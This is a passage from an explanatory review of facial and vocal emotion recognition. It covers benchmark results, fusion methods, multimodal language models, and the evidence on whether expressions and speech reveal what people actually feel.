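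Fine-tuning on emotion labels does not remove identity information, because the usual loss does not penalise using it. If one actress is cheerful in most of her training clips, the network can learn to associate her face with happiness. A test that includes the same actress will then overstate how well the system recognises expressions. DFEW, the most used set of film clips, has 16,372 clips from about 1,500 films, or eleven per film on average, so its scores could be inflated in this way unless all clips from a film are kept in the same fold. Some researchers have tried to separate identity from expression inside the network. One such system, IPD-FER, reached 88.9% on RAF-DB in 2022, about a point below EAC, a system of similar size from the same year. The lower score is only weak evidence against separating the two, since a network can score higher on familiar material by using identity.

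### Scores on photographs

RAF-DB is a set of faces labelled for seven emotions, with about forty labellers per face. In Georgiou and colleagues' comparison, the two systems from 2020 reached 85.4% and 86.3% accuracy on it. The best system had reached 92.0% by 2022, and the highest score since then is 92.6%, reached by one system in 2024 and another in 2026. The top five systems score within about half a percentage point of one another, so progress on this set has more or less stopped.

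AffectNet is much harder. With seven classes, accuracy rose from 59.2% in 2020 to 68.4% in 2025. Usually only one annotator labelled each face, and a second would often choose a different label, which limits how high any score can go. All these figures come from the original papers, which used different pre-training and image sizes, so a one-point gap between two systems means little.

No type of network stands out. Georgiou and colleagues found convolutional networks, transformers and mixtures of the two among the best still-image systems.

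### Scores on video

Three collections dominate research on expressions in video, and all of them draw heavily on films and television. *OpenAHBU* (2026) reports that DFEW comes from films alone, FERV39k adds online videos found by searching for particular kinds of scene, and MAFW mixes films, television dramas and short videos from YouTube and the Chinese site BiliBili. Researchers call these sets "in the wild" because lighting, pose and background vary, but many of the faces belong to actors. DFEW and FERV39k use seven emotion categories, and MAFW uses eleven.

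The scores below are weighted average recall, which is the same as accuracy. The first six rows come from Georgiou and colleagues' review. The rest come from *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2026), which tested two general-purpose models that take in images and text, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4.

| System | DFEW | FERV39k | MAFW |
|---|---|---|---|
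| C3D, a 2015 video network | 53.5 | 31.7 | 42.3 |
| Former-DFER, 2021 | 65.7 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| DFER-CLIP, 2023 | 71.3 | 51.7 | 52.6 |
| MAE-DFER, 2023 | 74.4 | 52.1 | 54.3 |
| S2D, 2024 | 76.0 | 52.6 | 57.4 |
| MMA-DFER, 2024, with sound | 77.5 | – | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on DFEW | 75.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL, no emotion training | 58.1 | – | 49.8 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters, no emotion training | 46.6 | – | 38.3 |

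Part of the rise came from self-supervised pre-training, as it did for speech. The usual method is the masked autoencoder, in which a network learns to reconstruct randomly hidden patches of a picture or video. Faces evidently make better pre-training material than general images or video. Pre-training the MAE-DFER network on videos of people talking instead of general videos of human actions raised its accuracy from 70.6% to 74.6% on DFEW and from 49.6% to 52.4% on FERV39k. S2D gained about five points on both sets when it started from AffectNet faces instead of ordinary photographs.

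The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL is much bigger than S2D but scored slightly lower on the same clips, so a large general model is not automatically better.

### Why video scores are lower

Deep learning can read emotion well from video recorded in a laboratory. On MMI and Oulu-CASIA, two sets of such videos, the best systems reach 92.5% on people they have never seen. Film clips are harder because they contain turned heads, motion blur, dark rooms and moving mouths, and a single label has to cover a face that may change several times. FERV39k has by far the most clips, 38,935 by the count in *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026), and the lowest scores, so a larger collection does not solve these problems.

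Models do worse on clips whose emotion people disagreed about. Ten people voted on each DFEW clip, and a clip enters the benchmark when at least six of them chose the same emotion. Pandey and colleagues split the test clips by how many voters had agreed. Their fine-tuned Qwen3-VL reached a UAR of 82.4% on clips where all ten agreed, but 51.8% where only six did. The version without emotion training fell from 67.4% to 37.7%.

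Many of the model's errors matched emotions that some viewers had chosen. On the full test set, the fine-tuned model chose the majority emotion for 75.4% of clips, an emotion with minority support for 15.7%, and another answer or none for 8.9%. A model that often confuses sadness with neutrality could match minority votes by chance, so Pandey and colleagues shuffled its wrong answers among clips with the same majority emotion and level of agreement. On clips where viewers disagreed, the real errors matched a minority vote 69% of the time, compared with 41% for the shuffled ones. The model was therefore responding to something in the particular clip that some viewers had also noticed.

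Rare emotions are another weakness. Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL had an accuracy of 75.4% but an unweighted average recall (UAR) of only 65.7%. UAR is the more useful figure for detecting fear or disgust in video because it gives each emotion equal weight, however rare it is.

### Three ways to combine face and voice

The simplest way to combine face and voice, called early or feature-level fusion, joins the list of numbers for the face to the list for the voice and gives the longer list to one classifier. The classifier can then learn combinations, for instance that a smile with a flat voice differs from a smile with a laugh. But early fusion needs both streams to be aligned in time, and the longer list means more parameters to learn from the same few clips.

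Decision-level fusion, also called late fusion, trains a separate system for each stream and combines their answers. Suppose the face system gives happiness 0.7 and anger 0.3, while the voice system gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are 0.45 and 0.55, so the combined answer is anger. If the camera fails, the voice system still works. But averaging cannot account for a smile meaning something different when the voice is angry.

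Schoneveld and colleagues describe a middle course, model-level fusion, in which the joined features pass through further layers that learn a shared representation. Cross-attention is a popular form of this. Each face frame supplies a query *q*, and each slice of sound supplies a key *k* and a value *v*, all of them lists of numbers that the network learns to compute. The frame receives a weighted sum of the sound values, with weights

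$$w_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where *d* is the length of the lists. Say there are three slices of sound, and the exponent is 2 for one that contains a laugh and 0 for the other two. The laugh then gets a weight of 0.79 and the others 0.11 each. This lets a network connect a smile to a laugh that came half a second later, which simple joining cannot do without a further component.

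All the learned forms of fusion depend on their input streams being present. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MERP*, note that models trained on complete text, video and sound often get much worse when one is missing in use. Streams often go missing because people mute themselves or turn away from cameras. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) introduced MIME, a set of 2,000 video segments, to test systems under such conditions.

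### The early case for learning both together

In *End-to-End Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tzirakis, Trigeorgis and colleagues extended the 2016 raw-waveform speech network to facial video. They knew of no earlier system that learned from sound and pictures together without any hand-designed features. They used RECOLA, a corpus of French speakers on video calls with continuous ratings of arousal and valence.

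The speech network takes six seconds of sound, or 96,000 numbers, scaled to even out differences in loudness between speakers. Twenty filters, each covering 5 milliseconds, pick up fine detail. Pooling then halves the number of time points, and 40 filters, each covering half a second, pick up slower patterns. Further pooling reduces the result to 1,280 features. For the face, a program tracks the head through the video and crops the images to 96 by 96 pixels. A ResNet-50 pretrained to classify everyday objects turns each crop into 640 features.

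They first trained each network separately, with its own two-layer LSTM on top. Then they discarded both LSTMs, joined the networks' features into lists of 1,920 numbers, added a new two-layer LSTM, and trained everything together. This is feature-level fusion, with the new LSTM modelling how the joined features change over time.

Earlier teams had usually trained their networks to minimise the squared error and then reported the CCC. Tzirakis and colleagues trained on the CCC directly, with the loss

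$$L = \frac{(1-\text{CCC}_{\text{arousal}}) + (1-\text{CCC}_{\text{valence}})}{2}$$

This change raised the speech network's CCC from .684 to .699 for arousal and from .249 to .311 for valence, tested on all 46 speakers in the corpus. Wagner and colleagues trained their transformers on the same kind of loss five years later.

The main results come from the AVEC 2016 contest, which used 27 of the speakers:

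| System, tested on RECOLA | Arousal CCC | Valence CCC |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | .715 | .369 |
| Face alone | .435 | .620 |
| Speech and face | .714 | .612 |
| Han and colleagues, hand-designed speech and face features | .610 | .463 |
| Huang and colleagues, hand-designed speech and face features | .770 | .545 |

Speech was better for predicting arousal, and the face was better for predicting valence. That makes sense, because excited people tend to speak louder and higher, while a smile is a fairly direct sign of pleasantness. The combined system matched the better single stream on each rating but did not beat it. Because it matched the better stream on both, its average over the two ratings was higher, at .663, against .542 for speech alone and .528 for the face alone.

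The advantage over hand-designed features also depends on the comparison. When Tzirakis and colleagues tested the standard feature sets on all 46 speakers, most set-ups scored between .300 and .382 on arousal, far below the .699 of the raw waveform. But in the contest data the organisers reached .648 with one of the same sets, and Han and colleagues reached .666 for arousal and .364 for valence from 13 simple speech measurements. Compared with those 13 measurements, the learned speech network gained about .05 on arousal and almost nothing on valence. The face network's gain on valence was larger, .620 against .507 for the organisers' landmark features. On the combined task, Huang and colleagues still had the best arousal score, although they also trained on the validation data. The test included so few people that small differences in this table could easily reverse with other speakers.

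Tzirakis and colleagues also smoothed, rescaled and time-shifted their predictions, keeping each step only if it helped on the validation set. The time shift, of up to 10 seconds, compensates for the raters' delay in responding. They also found individual cells in the speech network that had learned to track some of the measurements openSMILE computes by rule. In one unseen recording, the activity of these cells had correlations of .83 with the range of energy, .73 with loudness and .72 with average pitch.

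### Does the division of labour hold?

The idea that the face shows valence and the voice shows arousal holds only in part. Georgiou and colleagues list face-only systems tested on Aff-Wild2, a large set of online videos, and most did better on arousal than on valence. One scored .604 for arousal and .490 for valence, and another scored .622 and .539. A third did better on valence, with .385 for arousal and .545 for valence. People may show less excitement in their faces on work calls than in online videos. Speech systems have also caught up on valence, because pre-trained speech networks use the words. In Wagner and colleagues' tests on podcasts, speech alone gave a valence CCC above .6.

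For emotion categories in film clips, sound seems to add little to a good face model. MMA-DFER, which uses both, has the best published scores in Georgiou and colleagues' comparison, but it leads the face-only S2D by only 1.5 points on DFEW and 1.1 on MAFW. Its developers report a much larger gap on one DFEW fold, where the full system scored 77.9% and its visual encoder alone scored 67.2%. But they tested the visual encoder by training only a simple classifier on top of the frozen network, so the gap reflects the difference in training as well as the added sound.

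### The contests

Yearly contests have kept this research going since AVEC. One of them, Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-wild (ABAW), uses the Aff-Wild2 dataset. In Georgiou and colleagues' comparison, the valence CCC of the best single face-only models rose from .490 in the fifth edition to .545 in the eighth, though the organisers divided the validation videos differently from one edition to the next. By the tenth edition, in 2026, the tasks went well beyond naming expressions. *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) covers expressions, valence and arousal, action units and violence classification. The eleventh, at the ECCV 2026 computer vision conference, included recognising ambivalence and hesitancy. *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge* (2026) covers that task and learning several tasks at once.

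The MER contests have changed more. *MER 2026* (2026) describes the fourth edition's theme as a move from "Discriminative Emotion Recognition to Generative Emotion Understanding". Its four tracks cover recognising the emotion of the person a speaker is talking to, recognising fine-grained emotions, predicting which emotion description people prefer, and using physiological signals as an additional input. A network with seven fixed outputs cannot do most of this, which is one reason researchers have turned to language models.

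### Multimodal language models

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* that earlier neural systems are tied to the kinds of input and output they were trained on. A multimodal large language model takes in sound, images and text and answers in words, so a developer can change the task by changing the instruction. But without special training, such models do worse on emotion than on other multimodal tasks, according to Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*. Qwen3-VL's rise from 58% to 75% on DFEW after fine-tuning is consistent with this.

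Emotion-LLaMAv2, which Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse*, built around the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, is a good example of the specialised kind. It processes a clip in five steps:

1. A vision transformer called EVA encodes the middle frame in detail, on the assumption that short clips often peak there.
2. The same transformer encodes 16 frames from across the clip, with only four vectors kept for each, or 64 in all.
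3. Whisper, the speech recogniser, encodes the sound, which the system condenses to another 64 vectors.
4. A fusion module combines the three streams. One branch uses convolutions to catch short local patterns, another uses attention to link distant ones, and the module adds their outputs.
5. Small adapters convert everything into the format of the language model's own word vectors. The language model then receives these with a transcript of the speech and an instruction, and writes its answer.

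Peng and colleagues froze the encoders and trained only 71 million parameters, less than 1% of the total, in about three hours on four graphics cards. They taught the model to name emotions first, then to name and explain them, which worked better than training on both tasks at once (an average score of 66.6 against 64.2). They also dropped the face detector that the first Emotion-LLaMA had needed. The detector added little when the encoders were strong, and its errors spread to later steps, so this first stage of the standard pipeline is no longer essential.

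The data matter at least as much as the model's design. MMEVerse gathers about 129,000 clips from twelve existing datasets, including IEMOCAP, DFEW and MAFW. Peng and colleagues kept the original emotion labels and had other AI models write a description of each clip. One program picks the frame with the strongest facial movements, separate models describe the scene and the tone of voice, and GPT-4o combines the results into the final description. Human reviewers checked 50 clips from each dataset and agreed with more than 90% of the descriptions.

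The test part, MMEVerse-Bench, has 36,133 clips in 18 test sets. Nine cover basic emotions, and the others cover positive or negative sentiment, several emotions at once, emotions described in free wording, and the speaker's intention. Emotion-LLaMAv2 averaged 66.6, against 54.1 for AffectGPT, another model built for emotion recognition, and 52.7 for Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5-Omni. The average mixes several kinds of score, so it is useful only for comparing models.

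Even that comparison favours Emotion-LLaMAv2, because it had trained on other clips from the same datasets while the other models were tested as released. When Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni on MMEVerse, its score rose to 62.3, so more than two thirds of the gap came from the training data. The fusion module adds less than a point to the average score, and only 0.16 after the second stage of training.

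In tests with a single encoder, the system scored up to 58.9 using only sound and up to 57.7 using only the middle video frame. Sound plus that frame gave up to 61.7, and adding the 16-frame sequence gave 66.1. The prompt normally includes the transcript, so the picture-only version probably had the spoken words too, which would explain why it did nearly as well as the sound-only one. Combining encoders did not always help. One pairing of a sound encoder with a video encoder scored 57.9, a point below the sound encoder alone. Sarcasm remains a problem even with all the inputs. When a speaker said "Won! Yeah right, your whole family won" in an excited tone, the model classified the sentiment as positive.

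On another benchmark, MME-Emotion, Emotion-LLaMAv2 scored 43.3 for recognition, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39.3 and GPT-4o at 27.8. Both proprietary models worked without the sound and date from 2025 or earlier.

*E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the summer of 2026. The benchmark has 12,314 questions about 2,524 videos and separates expressed emotion, which the people on screen show, from evoked emotion, which viewers feel. Some questions are about one video and others are about a pair, such as which of two people seems more agitated. Guessing gives a score of about 40%, because half the questions have only two possible answers.

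| Model | Input | Expressed emotion | Evoked emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| SALMONN | sound | 43.6 | 43.3 |
| AffectGPT | video | 40.0 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.5-VL, 9 billion parameters | video | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | video | 61.7 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | video | 57.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni, 30 billion parameters | video and sound | 61.4 | 60.1 |

Adding sound made little difference for expressed emotion, where the best model used only the video, and may have helped slightly for evoked emotion. The expressed set favours vision, because Gao and colleagues used a face detector to pick its videos. A small open model did as well as GPT-5.4, and AffectGPT, a specialist model, did no better than guessing once the questions changed. GPT-5.4's score may be slightly inflated because it helped draft the reference answers, which people then checked.

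Models were much worse at comparing two videos than at describing one. On questions about expressed emotion, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4% for single videos, while the best model on pairs, the open InternVL3, scored 54.9%.

Gao and colleagues also asked the models for ratings and compared them with human ones. For expressed emotion, Qwen3-Omni's rank correlation with people was .77 for valence, .65 for arousal and .53 for dominance. The researchers then had five models vote on which of two clips ranked higher, and used a statistical model to turn the votes into ratings. Compared with Qwen3-Omni alone, this raised the correlation to .73 for arousal and .61 for dominance, its two weaker dimensions, but lowered it to .73 for valence.

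## Do the labels record what a person feels?

A network that scores 90% on naturalistic recordings agrees with the people who labelled them nine times out of ten. To conclude that a person is angry, a user must also infer that the person feels what observers see in their face. Vendors have sometimes made that inference for the user. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft promised that its Emotion API would detect what a person was feeling from video of their face. The company's website presented emotions such as anger and disgust as "cross-culturally and universally communicated".

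### What the step requires

Take the scowl, the face that most people associate with anger. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for reading anger from it:

- Reliability: angry people usually scowl.
- Specificity: people seldom scowl when they are not angry.
- Generalisability: both of these hold across studies, situations and cultures.
- Validity: the people whom the researchers counted as angry really were angry, preferably on evidence other than somebody's opinion.

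They grade reliability and specificity on a scale that earlier emotion researchers used. Scores above 70% count as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate, and 20% to 39% as weak. Anything lower doesn't support the claim.

Reliability gets most of the attention, but a little arithmetic shows that specificity matters more to anyone who wants to trust a scowl. Let *h* be the share of angry people who scowl, *f* the share of everyone else who scowls, and *b* the share of people who are angry in the first place. The chance that a scowling person is angry is then

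$$P(\text{angry} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose that 10% of people are angry, and that 30% of angry people and 5% of the others scowl. Then 40% of the people who scowl are angry. This figure would rise to 61% if 70% of angry people scowled, or to 77% if 30% of angry people still scowled but only 1% of the others did. Low reliability, meaning that few angry people scowl, causes a different problem. With the original figures, software that detects anger only from scowls would miss 70% of angry people.

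### How often angry people scowl

Psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Seth Pollak, neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, and computing researchers Stacy Marsella and Aleix Martinez together reviewed research on the six emotions in Ekman's classic list. They looked at both how people move their faces during an emotion and what observers infer from faces.

A meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, measured how often people make the predicted face when they feel an emotion. In a typical study, the experimenters showed people something likely to provoke an emotion, such as a film clip, checked what they felt, and recorded their faces. The predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in 11% to 35% for single emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) gives a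 figure of about 30% for anger. In an earlier and smaller version of the meta-analysis, people made the predicted face more often than chance for every emotion except fear. These results show a weak link between what people feel and the predicted face.

Specificity is the bigger gap, because most of these studies never reported how often the face appeared without the emotion, so *f* can't be estimated from them. The cases researchers have examined are discouraging. In two field studies, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winning judo fighters produced a Duchenne smile (raised cheeks and lip corners), which is reputed to be the sign of real happiness. Whether a fighter was facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

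People make the textbook expression for an emotion much more often when asked to pose it than they do spontaneously. Barrett and colleagues compared two studies of posed faces, which together covered students from seven countries, with figures for spontaneous faces, and found a large difference for several emotions. A posed angry face shows what people believe anger looks like. This helps explain why systems score so well on acted corpora, where actors and labellers share the same convention and the network learns it.

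Durán and Fernández-Dols later published their own updated analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). The average co-occurrence of an emotion with its predicted face was .13 for complete expressions and .23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between how strongly people reported an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted face was .30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces. A comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, on the grounds that the association is larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects reported in personality and social psychology.

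Both readings are fair because they answer different questions. A correlation of .30 is a respectable finding for a psychologist who wants to know whether emotion affects the face, but it is little help in judging one person. If feeling and expression both follow bell curves with that correlation, a person whose expression is stronger than average has a stronger feeling than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, since errors in measuring feelings and faces both lower the observed one. But those errors would have to be very large for the true correlation to support decisions about individuals.

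### What actors do with a whole scene

Emotions provoked in a laboratory are often mild, and asking people to pose an emotion can encourage stereotyped expressions. To try to avoid both problems, Le Mau and colleagues (Barrett was the senior author) used portraits of professional actors playing detailed scenes, taken from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his Harley. The researchers used 604 of the 731 photographs, leaving out those with hands over the face or a sharply tilted head.

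First, 839 people read the scenes without seeing the photographs and rated how far each one evoked 13 emotions. The highest rating decided the category, which made 128 scenes anger scenes. Three trained coders then listed the action units in every photograph. The researchers had to do this by hand, because their coders found that the available software got certain action units systematically wrong. They compared each face with the predicted face for its emotion, using a match score:

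$$m = \frac{2 \times \text{action units in both faces}}{\text{action units in the first} + \text{action units in the second}}$$

One predicted anger face has four action units: lowered brows (4), raised upper lids (5), tightened lids (7) and tightened lips (23). An actor who lowers the brows, tightens the lids and parts the lips shows three units, two of which match. Doubling the number of matches and dividing by the total number of units in both faces gives a score of 4/7, or .57.

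For most emotions, the median match was below .4. Happiness reached .50, and fear and surprise both reached .44. Awe reached .63, but only two scenes were in that category. Actors scowled in about 30% of anger scenes, close to the figure for spontaneous anger. About half of the scenes in which an actor scowled were anger scenes, compared with about a fifth of the whole collection. A scowl was therefore informative, but inferring anger from it would have been wrong about half the time. This figure was higher for anger than for the other eight emotions for which the researchers could calculate it. In the 444 most intense scenes, the average share of misleading faces rose from 58% to 77%, possibly because intense scenes often evoke several emotions at once.

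The researchers also used a clustering program to group the scenes without giving it the usual categories. Of the 34 groups with reasonably consistent faces, only one resembled a standard expression, the one for fear. The faces in another group all had the raised cheeks and lip corners of a happy smile, but the scenes were about happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

In the last part of the study, a new group of 842 people rated the faces alone, and another 845 rated the faces together with their scenes. Ratings of a face alone and ratings of its scene alone had a median correlation of .37. When people saw both, their ratings correlated more strongly with those of the scene alone (.84) than with those of the face alone (.66). Anger was the only emotion for which the face counted more. An annotator who sees only a cropped face can therefore judge the emotion differently from somebody who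 was in the room. AffectNet's annotators, like those of most photograph collections, mostly saw just the picture.

The study used still photographs by one photographer, who may have preferred unusual faces. Nobody asked the actors what they felt, so the "true" emotion is again a judgement, here about a written scene. The study therefore can't show how often people scowl when angry in ordinary life. It does show that skilled performers convey anger in many ways, which matters for systems that learn from film clips.

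### The case for universal expressions

Paul Ekman built the case for universal expressions in the late 1960s and early 1970s by travelling to places with little exposure to Western media. With Wallace Friesen, he told short stories to 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs. They chose the predicted face far more often than chance. Ekman also filmed nine Fore acting out how they would look in such stories and asked 34 American students to match each film to one of six emotions. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but surprise (27%) and fear (18%) were not reliably above chance. Many teams have since repeated the matching test with photographs and word lists, and Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the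 time, as Barrett acknowledges.

The main objection is that people have to choose from a fixed list of emotions. A person who sees a scowl and six emotion words cannot answer "concentrating" or "puzzled", and when experimenters offer other options, people often take them. When people label faces in their own words, agreement falls to weak or moderate in industrialised countries. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, 65% called a scowl anger, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces anger as well. People in the Trobriand Islands read the wide-eyed gasping face, which Westerners call fear, as a threat. Even Ekman's team had to steer people towards emotions, asking for an emotion word when a participant said that the woman in a photograph was just looking.

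People in different cultures agreed more on valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, than on specific emotions. The Hadza chose the predicted face more often than chance when the alternatives differed in valence. Tests with the Himba of Namibia and the Trobriand Islanders also found that people could read valence from faces, though not arousal. The claim that software can tell pleasant from unpleasant across cultures therefore has better support than the claim that it can tell anger from disgust.

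Defenders of universality expect much of this variation and explain it by display rules (customs about which emotions to show), by people controlling their faces, and by something like regional accents. Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors replied to Barrett in the press that Darwin had claimed universality only for a particular set of expressions. These arguments may be right, but they don't help anyone who wants to read feelings from faces. If humans did evolve an anger face but usually hide it out of politeness, a camera will usually record only the polite face.

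### Six million videos

The strongest recent evidence for the universal view came from deep learning. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), a study done with researchers at Google, used six million public videos from 144 countries to test whether people everywhere make the same expressions on the same kinds of occasion.

The researchers first needed a network to label expressions. English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, and gave 273,599 ratings, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, explain that the raters got no training, examples or definitions because the aim was to capture how an ordinary person would see the face. The team trained a face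 network with an LSTM on these ratings and kept the 16 expressions it recognised best.

They ran this network over three million videos from mobile phones, while another network assigned each video to some of 653 contexts, such as weddings or fireworks. Faces that the raters would call "awe" were more common in videos of fireworks, "triumph" in sport and "amusement" in practical jokes. For each of 12 world regions, the researchers made a table of how strongly each expression was associated with each context. They correlated these tables and found that the regions shared 70% of the associations. Each of the 16 expressions had its own pattern of contexts, which held around the world.

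Some of this evidence holds even if the labels name the wrong emotion. The raters all came from one country and chose from a list of emotion words, and Scientific American quotes Barrett's warning that their beliefs may have ended up in the network. If those beliefs led them to label a certain grimace "triumph" when it was really relief, the network would still find that grimace at sporting events in both Brazil and Japan, because it applies the same standard everywhere and the pattern comes from the videos rather than the label.

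The word "triumph" came from the raters, so finding faces labelled "triumph" at sports matches cannot confirm that the people there felt triumphant. The network also has only 16 categories, so it can't detect an expression that matters in Ethiopia but that raters in India had no word for, which biases the comparison towards similarity. The context may also have influenced the labels. The raters saw whole clips, so they may have called a face triumphant partly because the person was in a stadium, and the network could then have learned to associate face paint or floodlights with triumph. Cowen and his colleagues did check whether faces had influenced the context labels. In a second set of three million videos, they took the contexts only from titles and descriptions, and found a similar but slightly weaker pattern.

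The 70% figure measures how alike the regions are, and it would be just as high if the associations were weak. If joyful faces appeared in 6% of wedding videos and 5% of all others in every region, the regions would match perfectly, but a joyful face would be almost no help in identifying a wedding. In a news release for the University of California, Anwar turned the result into the claim that different cultures share about 70% of the facial expressions they use, and quoted Keltner's view that it supports Darwin's theory of universal expression. Cowen was more careful, telling Scientific American, "We don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements," and adding that the team did not claim to infer it.

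Two later studies come closer to recording what the person making the expression feels. For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a team from the company Hume AI and several universities asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate faces in photographs and say in their own language what each expression meant. A network trained to predict these meanings found 28 distinct dimensions. Using raters from six countries reduces the problem of relying on a single group, but they were still interpreting faces they had copied. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is evidence that faces carry information about feelings, but a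 pattern that is clear across 45,000 videos can still be a poor guide to any one of them, as the correlation of .30 shows.

### Speakers who rated themselves

For speech, researchers have tested more directly whether labels match feelings, by asking speakers what they felt. In *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech*, Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2009) recorded 28 people playing a shooting game in teams of two. After each session, the players watched the recordings and rated their own arousal and valence every ten seconds. Six observers then rated 2,400 of the speech segments, with three observers rating each segment. The players' ratings correlated with the observers' average at .33 for arousal and .41 for valence.

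The researchers trained one model on the players' ratings and one on the observers', using the same 117 hand-designed speech features. The observers' model reached a correlation with its own labels of .55 for arousal and .41 for valence, compared with .25 and .18 for the players' model. Part of this gap comes from noise, because each segment had one player's rating but an average of three observers' ratings, and averaging reduces the effect of individual errors. The players also saw the game on screen while they rated and the observers did not, so the two groups based their ratings on different evidence.

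Better networks haven't closed the gap. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) fine-tuned WavLM, a pre-trained speech network similar to wav2vec 2.0, on observers' ratings from MSP-Podcast. They then tested it on two other corpora that also have speakers' own ratings. MuSE holds 273 English monologues of about two minutes each, and the speakers rated themselves straight after talking. In IEMOCAP, some of the actors rated their own turns later, while watching the recording.

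| Comparison | Arousal CCC | Valence CCC |
|---|---|---|
| MuSE: observers and speakers | -.04 | .30 |
| MuSE: network and observers | .48 | .42 |
| MuSE: network and speakers | .03 | .26 |
| IEMOCAP: observers and speakers | .56 | .78 |
| IEMOCAP: network and observers | .61 | .45 |
| IEMOCAP: network and speakers | .53 | .42 |

On MuSE, the network had learned to estimate how agitated people sound, which was unrelated to how agitated they reported feeling. Its valence estimates matched the speakers' own reports almost as well as the human observers' ratings did, though those matched only modestly. Because the observers' labels limit its performance, more training on them is unlikely to help much. Models that used only the transcripts did slightly better on valence, with a best score of .34, and about the same on arousal.

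Results on IEMOCAP are much more encouraging, but they may overstate how well the method works. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to timing, since an actor who watches a recording before rating it is judging it as an observer would. Acting probably also raises agreement, because actors try to make the emotion visible. When El-Tawil's team trained the speech network further on IEMOCAP's self-ratings, its valence score on MuSE fell from .26 to .04.

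El-Tawil and colleagues also found a condition under which the step seemed to work. They used gpt-oss-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to rate from 1 to 5 how much each piece of speech mattered personally to the speaker. The same model's estimates of valence agreed with the speakers' own ratings at a CCC of .8 for MuSE monologues rated 5, but agreement was close to zero for those rated 1 or 2. This makes sense, because somebody describing their own divorce reveals more about their feelings than somebody describing a hypothetical problem. But the CCC also rises when the ratings are more spread out, even if the errors stay the same size, and personally important stories may simply be more extreme in both directions. The researchers report almost no linear correlation between importance and valence, but very happy and very unhappy stories would cancel out in that calculation. The result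 needs repeating with human judgements of importance.

Speech networks get much of their valence score from words, but studies of written messages suggest that words often don't reveal what the writer feels. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions that people reported while writing to a customer service department with the emotions that outside annotators read in the messages. The annotators repeatedly labelled messages neutral when the writers had reported annoyance. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found limits to how well outsiders could match writers' own labels, even after merging 28 emotions into seven groups.

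### What would count as the right answer?

Self-reports are also imperfect training labels. People can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and some have great difficulty putting feelings into words, a condition called alexithymia. Self-reports also depend on memory and on how researchers collect them. For *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (2020), the researchers told participants in a debate to report what they had felt, not what their faces showed. But the participants did this while watching video of themselves, because footage from head-mounted cameras held too little information to jog their memory.

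Barrett and colleagues looked for a bodily or brain measurement that identifies an emotion without human judgement and found none. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and it also rises in many other emotions. Brain-scan studies have found patterns for individual emotions, but the patterns differ from study to study. Every test of the link between face and feeling therefore compares one human judgement with another, whether made by the participant, the scientist or an observer.

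This is a problem of construct validity, which means whether a measure captures what it is named after. We can check a bathroom scale against known weights, but emotion researchers have no equivalent standard for feelings. Low agreement between speakers and observers therefore doesn't prove the observers wrong, since some speakers may misjudge their own feelings. But a vendor who claims to detect feelings can check that claim only against speakers' own accounts, and the evidence that the system's output matches those accounts is poor.

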